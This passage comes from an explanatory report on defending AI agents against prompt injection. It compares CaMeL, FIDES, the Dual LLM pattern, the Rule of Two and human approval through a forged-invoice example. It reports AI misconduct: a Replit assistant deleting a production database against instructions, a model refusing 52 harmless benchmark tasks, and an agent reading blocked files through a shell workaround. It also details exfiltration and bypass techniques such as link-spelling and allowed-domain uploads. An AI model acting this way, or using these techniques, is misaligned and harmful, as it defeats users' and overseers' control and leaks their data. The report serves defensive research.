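Agents that run on one company's service can do without some of this, because every message passes through the service. OpenAI's interface for managed agents records an item each time one agent starts a subagent, sends it input, interrupts it or closes it. For a message to an existing subagent, the item contains the sender's and recipient's identifiers and the content, which can be plain text or encrypted, according to OpenAI's developer reference. A developer investigating a wrong payment could use these fields to find which agent sent the instruction and which received it.

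The reference describes the sender field as the ID of the sending agent and the encrypted field as a payload exchanged between agents. These descriptions do not mention a signature or state who holds the encryption key. A developer should therefore treat the identifiers as OpenAI's record of what happened on its own service, which is probably accurate but which an outside party like the bank could not verify. Encryption could even make an investigation harder, because a developer who cannot decrypt the content would see that the assistant had sent the subagent something but not whether it included the false payment limit.

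An agent's configuration can list the outside MCP tools the agent may call and refer to a credential in a vault by an identifier, so the configuration doesn't need to contain the credential itself.

### Checking an agent's stated grounds

A valid token lets the bank confirm that the agent is allowed to pay suppliers, but not that the clerk's request supports this payment. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this gap. Agents often attach a reason to a tool call, but a model can write a plausible reason that omits the email that prompted the call. Zhu and Wang instead have the agent fill in a structured form that states the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the level of risk, the policy rules relied on and any untrusted text the agent has used.

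Server-side software treats the form as a set of unproven claims. It compares them with facts it holds independently, including the actual tool call and an "intent certificate" recording what the user's request permits. The action can go ahead if the claims match and the ordinary permission checks also allow it. The software sends uncertain or incomplete claims to a person for review, and refuses the action if the claims contradict the facts. The strictest result always applies, so a well-written form cannot give the agent any extra authority.

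For an amount of money, let *b*(*x*) be the sum in the tool call, *b*(*e*) the sum claimed on the form, and *b*(*C*) the most that the certificate permits. The server requires

*b*(*x*) ≤ *b*(*e*) ≤ *b*(*C*).

If the certificate limits unapproved payments to €1,000, an agent that tries to pay €4,800 fails the first comparison if it declares €900 and the second if it declares the true amount. The server also records untrusted text in the agent's input, and refuses the request if the form contradicts that record by leaving out the supplier's email.

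A €900 payment to the attacker's account would pass the test on amounts. The server would catch it only if the certificate also specified the destination, and the clerk's request to deal with the new invoices does not include one. Somebody has to turn that request into precise limits. Zhu and Wang assume that the server's facts are correct.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 scenarios. The software gave the specified result in every one and let through none of the 96 that contained a serious contradiction. This shows that the program follows its specification, but the researchers wrote both the specification and the scenarios. When hosted language models generated the forms in an exploratory test, Zhu and Wang counted agreement in only 156 of 224 attempts (70%).

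A further test drew on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The existing controls for high-risk actions already kept all 12 attack proposals from going straight through. Zhu and Wang's check refused them instead, which would spare a clerk from having to spot the fraud, but the test did not include an attack that only the new check would have stopped. The prototype also only created drafts, so approving a draft and sending the money remain untested.

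## Architectures that keep untrusted text away from decisions

In most of the designs described so far, the model that decides whether to pay the €4,800 has already read the forged notice. Some engineers think this is the basic mistake, and that a model with the power to act should never read untrusted text, or should lose that power once it has.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he called the controller, runs the tools and passes results around as named variables. In the invoice case it would go like this:

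1. The clerk asks what the newest invoice is for, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the newest invoice email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
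4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the clerk, and the controller fills in the text.

The quarantined model may treat the forged notice as genuine, but it cannot make payments, and its answer never reaches the model that can. Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice" and "not an invoice". If software confirms that the answer is one of those categories, the privileged model may receive it, because the answer has no room for an instruction.

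He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. It also doesn't protect a clerk who pastes hostile text into the request. A link or image address in the displayed text can contain private data, which goes to the attacker when the clerk clicks the link or the image loads, so the controller has to restrict links and images too.

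Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another flaw, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different address. The privileged model's plan stays the same, but it will send the document to that address without having read any of the injection.

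### CaMeL: a program whose values carry their history

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted form of Python, before anything untrusted arrives.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and can specify the format of the answer.
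3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from other values keeps a link to them.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags and the values against a policy. It then runs the call, refuses it, or asks the user.

For the clerk's request to deal with the new invoices, the program might be:

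```
for email in new_invoice_emails():
    bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email,
                             format = {amount: number, account: IBAN})
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The operator's policy for the payment tool might be:

```
allow pay(account, amount) only if
    account is in the firm's supplier records
    and (amount <= 1000 or the clerk approves)
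```

When the €4,800 bill arrives, the program already exists, so the forged notice cannot add a line to it. The quarantined model reads the notice but can return only a number and an account. Neither can raise the payment limit, which is in the policy. Because €4,800 is over that limit, the interpreter refers the payment to the clerk. The emailed request to send copies of other invoices to an outside auditor fails even sooner, because no line of the program sends copies.

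If an attacker asks for €900 and supplies a new bank account, the request reaches the policy, which rejects the account. This solves the problem with Bob's address. The tags on readers work similarly. If the clerk asks the assistant to email a summary of the month's bills to somebody outside the firm, the policy can check whether that person may read every bill used in the summary.

CaMeL does not stop false data in a permitted field. Suppose a known supplier sends a bill for €98 and adds a sentence that makes the quarantined model report €980. The answer is a number, the account is in the firm's records, and the amount is under the limit, so the firm pays ten times what it owes. The interpreter records that the number came from an outsider, but the amounts on honest invoices also come from outsiders, so a policy that refused such numbers would block all payments.

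*CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to add formal verification to CaMeL, points out that policies can block some unsafe tool calls even when the model's plan is corrupted. But somebody has to write and maintain those policies.

Planning everything in advance also rules out some useful requests. If a user asks the assistant to carry out whatever updates the company wiki lists, nobody can write the program before reading the wiki. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports tests in which CaMeL's planner got around this limit when asked to follow the instructions in a file. It wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction needed. With policy checks turned off, this gave whoever wrote the file the control that CaMeL is meant to withhold.

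### FIDES: labels that spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES two months after CaMeL. FIDES lets the planner work one step at a time. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be public, secret, or a list of the people who may read the data.

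When the agent derives new data *z* from *x* and *y*, the new label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. For lists of readers, the join is the intersection, since only somebody who may read both ingredients may read the mixture.

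Suppose the assistant drafts a note from the firm's payment rules and the supplier's email:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules | Trusted | Clerk, manager, auditor |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Clerk, manager, supplier |
| Note based on both | Untrusted | Clerk, manager |

Software checks these labels against two basic policies before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it and every argument that matters are trusted. Data may be sent out only if every recipient is on its list of readers. The assistant therefore cannot make a payment based on the note, or send the note to the auditor or back to the supplier.

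Once an ordinary agent reads the supplier's email, this rule makes its whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can make no more payments in that conversation without approval. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted text in variables, as Willison's controller does, but only where the text would lower the label of the conversation. The planner can still see trusted fields, and it can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. The policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing an untrusted body.

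Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable and lose its own powers, or it can send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed format. Software enforces the format as that model writes, so a yes-or-no question can produce only yes or no.

FIDES adds the format to the label. Formats have an order,

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text,

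according to how much information they can hold. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight options. A policy may accept a one-bit answer from an untrusted email as grounds for an action while still rejecting free text. The sender can make the answer wrong, so that the assistant treats an advertisement as an invoice, but cannot fit a payment instruction into a "yes".

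The confidentiality guarantee covers data that the agent sends, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choice of actions. If an assistant writes to the landlord only when the bank balance is low, the landlord learns something about the balance from receiving a message. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would forbid too many ordinary tasks.

### Two leaks in CaMeL's tracking

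CaMeL does try to track what a program's choices reveal, but Garby and colleagues found a case that it misses. It follows a pattern that computer scientists have known since the 1970s:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "The balance is over 10,000")
```

If the balance is over €10,000, the third line sets `low` to false, and CaMeL marks `low` as secret. The test on the fourth line then fails, so the instruction that would have changed `rich` never runs. CaMeL, like any monitor that follows only the instructions that run, therefore never marks `rich` as secret. The email goes out, although the decision to send it depended on the balance.

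The second leak is in the software around the interpreter, which retries failed attempts. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, and nothing tracks the retries, so a suitable program could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

The supplier cannot exploit either leak just by sending an email, because the planner writes the program before the system opens the email. The leaks matter mainly because they undermine the guarantee CaMeL promises. Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof that its labels do not leak in these ways, apart from what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The language has a command, "endorse", for treating untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find every place where a program does so.

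### Six patterns and what they forbid

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, generalise from systems like these. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, and ask instead what an agent must give up. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Each of their six patterns enforces some part of this by forbidding something:

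| Pattern | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not see the results of its actions, and may choose only from a fixed list |
| Plan then execute | Tool results may not change the list of actions that the model chose at the start |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not use harmful tools or affect how the agent reads the others |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted text, and the model that reads it may not use tools |
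| Code then execute | The agent may not take any step outside the program it wrote beforehand |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt may not remain in the input when the model writes its reply |

The last pattern is for cases where the user is the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the customer's request into a database search, and the software deletes the request before the model writes up the results.

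Map-reduce suits tasks such as finding the month's invoices among many files and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, and the agent then collects the files marked as invoices. An attacker can still get a hostile file into the email, but could also do so by writing a real invoice.

The patterns differ in how much an injection can still change. Plan-then-execute fixes which tools the agent calls, but an injection can alter the data passed to them. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. Code-then-execute has the same weakness unless the developer adds policies, as in CaMeL.

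### AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces released in 2024. It has 97 ordinary user tasks in four groups, called suites, and 35 attacker's goals:

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 |
| Slack (messages and web pages) | 21 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 |

Each test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal from the same suite and hides the injection in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Pairing every task with every goal in its suite gives 949 combinations. Short programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

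The programs that judge whether an attack succeeded sometimes make mistakes. Costa and colleagues found that these programs counted some attacks as successful even though a policy had blocked the tool call. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the travel attacks can be counted as successful when an agent merely quotes a hotel review.

AgentDojo's built-in attacks have also become too easy to resist. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, rebuilt the benchmark for teams of agents and found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence. They warn that this doesn't show the model is immune, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

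Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs in the banking suite and found that in 97 of them, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call. For example, an attacker might try to steal money while the user wants a summary of recent transactions. Any system that plans before it reads will stop nearly all of these attacks. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already includes the tools the attacker needs. The invoice case belongs with these 47 because the assistant has to make payments anyway.

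### Task success, attacks and running cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. The completion rates here are averages over the four suites, and the attack counts leave out the ones that the benchmark misjudged:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, checks turned off | 61% | 21 |
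| FIDES with label checks | 50% | 0 |

The label checks stop the attacks whether or not the agent hides text in variables. Hiding the text recovers some of the lost tasks. Costa and colleagues emphasise this gain, which was 8 percentage points and rose to 16 with the reasoning model o1. But FIDES with GPT-4o still scored about 34 points lower than an undefended agent. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a bill or letter and act on it, which the labels prohibit.

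CaMeL's results depend heavily on its policies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL across all four suites, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the competing system the paper proposes. On the banking suite, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with its policies blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without them. With the policies off, it still resisted the harder attacks in 138 of 141 runs on one model. On these fixed attacks, most of the protection came from planning before reading, while the policies stopped the last few attacks but greatly reduced the number of completed tasks.

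Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in their own language, keeps its checks always on and did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies. It resisted the attack in 1,294 of the 1,296 runs that included one. In the other two, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the "endorse" command, this attack failed, but so did some legitimate tasks of the same kind.

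CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient and give no such figure for it, but they note that each question to the quarantined model adds another turn.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It counts a task as failed whenever a policy blocks a step, while the undefended agent acts freely. In real use, an agent without labels would have to ask a person before every consequential action, and an agent with labels only when a check fails. In the invoice case, asking the clerk about the €4,800 is the right result, but the usual scoring would count it as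 a failure. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed for the tasks it completed. With the reasoning model o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by showing the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid steps that would fail a check. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once. That saves time, but a user who skims the email may approve an injection along with the jobs.

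### When one agent instructs another

Guaranteeing the security of each agent separately does not secure a system that combines them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an orchestrator with two subagents, one for a database and one for sending messages, and ran CaMeL without policies on all three. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator never read the planted text, but its program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the attacker's instruction and added the email to its plan.

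They also prove that the problem is general, assuming only that agents can pass on what their tools return. If an agent that reads untrusted data has a subagent, some request will lead it to include that data in the subagent's instructions. If the agent is itself a subagent, its parent can include the agent's first answer in the next instructions it sends. Either way, untrusted data ends up in the place meant for instructions from the receiving agent's user.

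Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables that it does not. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when they pass to the other agent. In the invoice case, the assistant could send the accountancy agent the message "pay the attached bill" and put the amount in a variable, so a false payment limit would never appear in the instruction.

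Averaged over five models, attacks on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. This is partly because the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output. The benchmarks didn't describe the tools' output formats, so the researchers first had to add those descriptions.

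### Agents that use a screen

This approach can also work for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, even though such an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance, with branches for the different possibilities. The program queries a quarantined vision model about what is on the screen, compares the answer with a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes one of the branches. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

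The system reportedly retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, and a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the system completed 28% of them. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step.

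The attacker can no longer add actions, but can still influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The program had a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped some versions of the attack but not others, and a second vision model had trouble telling fake banners from real ones. CaMeL's policies are little help here because, although a policy can restrict a tool called "pay", the agent is using "click", and the effect of a click depends on what is under it.

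### Judging an action by where its parts came from

Other work from 2026 lets the planner read untrusted text after all and checks the provenance of each action it proposes. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, use an invoice as their example. A user asks an agent to pay a bill to account B, and the bill contains a line saying to pay account C instead. The amount may come from the bill, but the recipient has to come from the user. If *K* is the information from the user and the operator, and *G* is everything the agent reads while working, then an action is acceptable when

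- *K* authorises the operation and its target, and
- *K* or *G* supports the other details.

The request to pay account C fails the first test, however official it looks. CaMeL could enforce the same rule with a policy. PROVISO instead trains a small neural network on the outcomes of past decisions, with each piece of text marked by its source, and never gives the network the rule. The network also compares the proposed action with an alternative, so it can select payment to account B where a filter would block the payment and leave the bill unpaid.

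Yan and colleagues report that no competing defence beat PROVISO on both security and usefulness in any of four kinds of test. For injection, however, PROVISO runs both alternatives in a copy of the environment before choosing between them, which is easy in a benchmark but much harder with a real bank.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) separates suggesting an action from authorising it. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file identifier the agent needs. A request in the same result to send a copy to a stranger would go beyond what the user allowed. The system, SARA, looks for text in tool results that could prompt an action and records where it came from. Later calls with real effects must be supported by the user's goal and by earlier authorised steps, and each argument needs support too.

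SARA also gives information no extra authority when it is repeated. If an attacker puts a new account number in an email and arranges for it to turn up again in a later search so that it looks established, SARA still treats the number as coming from an outsider. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in SARA's four main tests, which used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way.

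Both systems can handle tasks that CaMeL cannot plan for, but they give up its guarantee, because a model judges whether the evidence supports the action and an attacker may be able to mislead that model. AuthGraph, described in the same paper, keeps more of the separation. Before the agent reads anything, AuthGraph uses the user's request to work out which tools the task should need and which sources may supply the critical arguments. It then compares the agent's steps with that plan.

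The clerk's request includes no account details, so an assistant under such a rule can pay only suppliers already in the firm's records. A person will have to approve the first bill from any new supplier.

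## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some engineers expect a version of the forged notice to fool the assistant eventually, so they would put less effort into stopping it and more into minimizing the firm's losses when it succeeds.

### Planning for a forgery that works

David C reaches this position from the comparison with SQL injection. Since nobody can make the model reliably tell instructions from data, he advises designers to imagine the attacker using the model's tools directly and to work out the worst that could happen. For the office assistant, that means imagining the email's author logged in to the firm's bank account. If the firm cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He distrusts filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. He recommends logging failed tool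 calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them.

His worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases and few of them were protected. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults, and he thinks language models could go the same way.

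In December 2025, OpenAI similarly described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published the following March, reports that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering than like commands to ignore previous instructions. One email from 2025, written like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, it worked half the time. Filters that sort inputs into malicious and harmless usually miss such emails, because they would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

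OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer assumes that some customers will deceive the worker, so software caps the refund. In the invoice case, the €1,000 limit would likewise go in the payment software, where a deceived assistant cannot raise it.

*State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published by the security non-profit OWASP in June 2026, provides evidence from deployed systems. The previous year's edition had listed plausible threats. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the new edition links nearly every category of risk to real vulnerabilities or breaches, and associates prompt injection with six of its ten categories. It also includes a case with no attacker, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database in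 2025 after being told to change nothing. Limits on the assistant's powers would help there too, but authenticating its instructions would not, because they were genuine and the assistant disobeyed them.

### Three dangerous properties

The best-known rule for choosing limits comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The attacker uses the untrusted content to tell the agent what to fetch and where to send it. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these three capabilities.

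Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies fixed most of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They cannot do this for a user who recombines the three properties by connecting several tools through MCP. GitHub's MCP server had all three by itself, since it could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, finds that agents in businesses often combine all three.

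Willison's rule is about stolen data, and the forged notice is after money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both by widening two of the properties. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of the following in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

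An agent that needs all three must not act on its own. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

### The Rule of Two and the invoice assistant

The office assistant has all three properties, so the firm has to restrict one of them:

| Property | What gives the assistant this property | How the firm could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Suppliers' emails | Let it read only email from trusted senders |
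| B | The inbox and the bank account | Give it copies of invoices and no access to either |
| C | Paying bills and sending email | Let it prepare payments for the clerk to approve |

Restricting A would shut out new suppliers and would not stop a dishonest supplier or someone who had taken over a real supplier's mailbox. Restricting B would leave the assistant able to read invoices but not pay them, so the remaining option is to restrict C.

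The clerk does not need to approve every payment. In Meta's example, an email assistant may write to trusted recipients without asking. Similarly, the invoice assistant could pay up to €1,000 to any account in the supplier records and refer everything else to the clerk, provided the payment software enforces both conditions. The clerk's review would then stop the €4,800 bill. A dishonest supplier could still send fifty false bills for €1,000 each, so the software also needs a cap on the daily total.

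Meta also allows an agent to change its powers during a session, as long as the change cannot complete the attack. An agent might research a new supplier on the web with no access to the firm's data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the accounts. An instruction from the supplier's website would still be in the agent's input, but the agent could not send the data out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft. He then added a correction noting that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, but an agent with no private data can still do damage if it acts on a stranger's text. An exception for that pair would fix the rule but make it less simple. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to ordinary security practice and warns that users may blindly confirm warnings.

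### Limits with holes in them

Attackers can get around a limit by using what it still permits, and Willison has collected cases in which they got data out this way. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to a short list of domains, but one of them was Anthropic's own. Researchers planted instructions that made the agent upload files there using the attacker's account, from which the attacker could retrieve them. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked the model from opening certain protected files, so the model read them with a shell command instead.

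To stop Claude from putting private data in a web address, Anthropic restricted Claude's tool for opening web pages to addresses the user had typed, addresses a search had returned, and links on pages the tool had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links that spelled their name. The site's server logged each letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in this way.

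A list of permitted actions can help the attacker. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which commands ran. The tampering changed what normally harmless commands did, and Cursor ran them without asking because they were on the approved list.

These were ordinary design mistakes that could be fixed permanently once found, whereas no one can promise a permanent fix for a model's errors of judgment. Finding every channel is difficult, however. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached eligible ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests in general. It does not stop an injection from affecting an answer, and OpenAI's head of security said it was meant for people at elevated risk because it disables some functionality. Willison approved of the design but concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not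 robustly protect against a determined attacker.

### The case against strict separation

CaMeL and FIDES aim for stronger protection than a list of limits, but people who favour limits doubt that it is practical. Willison points out that such designs help developers who build an application but not users who combine tools themselves. According to The Decoder, OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging".

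This takes considerable work. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds FIDES-style labels to existing MCP servers. For every tool, a developer has to specify the structure of the results, write a function that carries labels from the inputs to the results, and write or choose a policy. If the developer forgets to label a tool, the version of FIDES described in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) treats it as trusted and public, so an unlabelled email tool would deliver the forged notice as trusted text. Developers can save work by deriving policies from MCP's tool annotations, if they trust the server.

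Open-ended work is harder, particularly for CaMeL, which cannot plan a task whose steps depend on a document it has not read. FIDES can plan as it goes, but in tests both systems completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

Critics could also say in mid-2026 that mainstream products had barely adopted strict separation. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. Microsoft and GitHub also added optional labels to GitHub's MCP server and experimental checks to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The checks are off by default and cover only selected tools from GitHub's server.

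The largest change since then was to check agents' actions rather than to adopt separation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions of its coding agent on most individual and team plans would use an automated classifier to judge each action. In October, Anthropic said that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive or inconsistent with the user's request, but the model that chooses the actions still reads untrusted text. The complaint about adoption therefore still largely holds, although it is more about cost and convenience than about whether separation works.

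### Limits as a crude form of separation

Supporters of separation can reply that the Rule of Two does the same job less precisely, because it is based on what an agent could do in a session, whereas FIDES tracks what the agent has read. In Microsoft's example, a coding assistant has access to public and private code, and a stranger files a public request asking it to post some of the private code. Under the Rule of Two, an assistant that can read both and post publicly needs supervision throughout. With FIDES's labels, it can work unsupervised on public code or on private code, and the software intervenes only if the assistant has read both untrusted text and private data and then tries to post publicly.

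Advocates of limits already use some separation. Meta's example of an internal coding agent filters the agent's sources by author, which requires a provenance label. David C recommends the idea, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. After reading a supplier's email, the assistant could do only what the supplier could, so it could submit a bill but not pay it. FIDES's rule about untrusted data has much the same effect.

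Both approaches apply the same checks to the payment. The account must be in the supplier records, and the clerk must approve anything over €1,000. The approaches differ on actions that nobody wrote a check for. CaMeL would ignore an emailed request for copies of other suppliers' invoices, but an assistant with limited powers might send them unless somebody had also restricted its email.

The other half of the reply is that limits remove the combination of abilities that makes an agent worth having. People want an assistant that can read strangers' email, knows the firm's business and gets things done. Meta concedes that some uses people want do not fit its rule, such as a process that runs in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. In Microsoft's view, asking a person to approve every consequential action scales poorly, makes people less vigilant and takes away the autonomy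 that makes agents useful. Strict separation also needs approvals, but fewer.

### What the person approving sees

Human approval can act as a trusted channel if the person sees facts that the model did not write and the answer returns by a route that the model's input cannot imitate. Suppose a clerk approves a payment by typing "yes" to an AI assistant, which then tells the payment software that the clerk agreed. An email claiming that the clerk has already agreed might lead the assistant to send the same message. A button in the payment software avoids this by sending the clerk's approval directly to the software. The software can also tie the approval to one amount and one account, which the assistant cannot change afterwards.

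OpenAI's Safe Url, a safeguard in ChatGPT, is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. A user who is asked to confirm can judge the data itself without relying on the agent's explanation.

Microsoft's prompts for FIDES name the tool and the label that caused the block, which Microsoft admits is coarse. In a sample policy for posting to a Teams channel, the warning lists the people who would gain access, but only by user ID. Unless the software replaces the IDs with names, the clerk has to approve a list of long strings of letters and digits.

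Approval prompts also protect users only from actions that trigger them. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious tool description redirected a messaging tool that the user had already approved.

Even an accurate prompt may not reveal the fraud. If the clerk sees the supplier's name, the true amount and the attacker's account number, they will notice the problem only if they remember the supplier's real account number. The software should therefore show the account on file next to the new one and highlight the difference.

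### Approval fatigue

The best evidence on whether people read these prompts comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer because it was replacing the prompts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a forged notice would be most likely to succeed at the end of a long batch of invoices.

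The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a clerk paying out real money might be more careful. But the decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the stakes didn't change.

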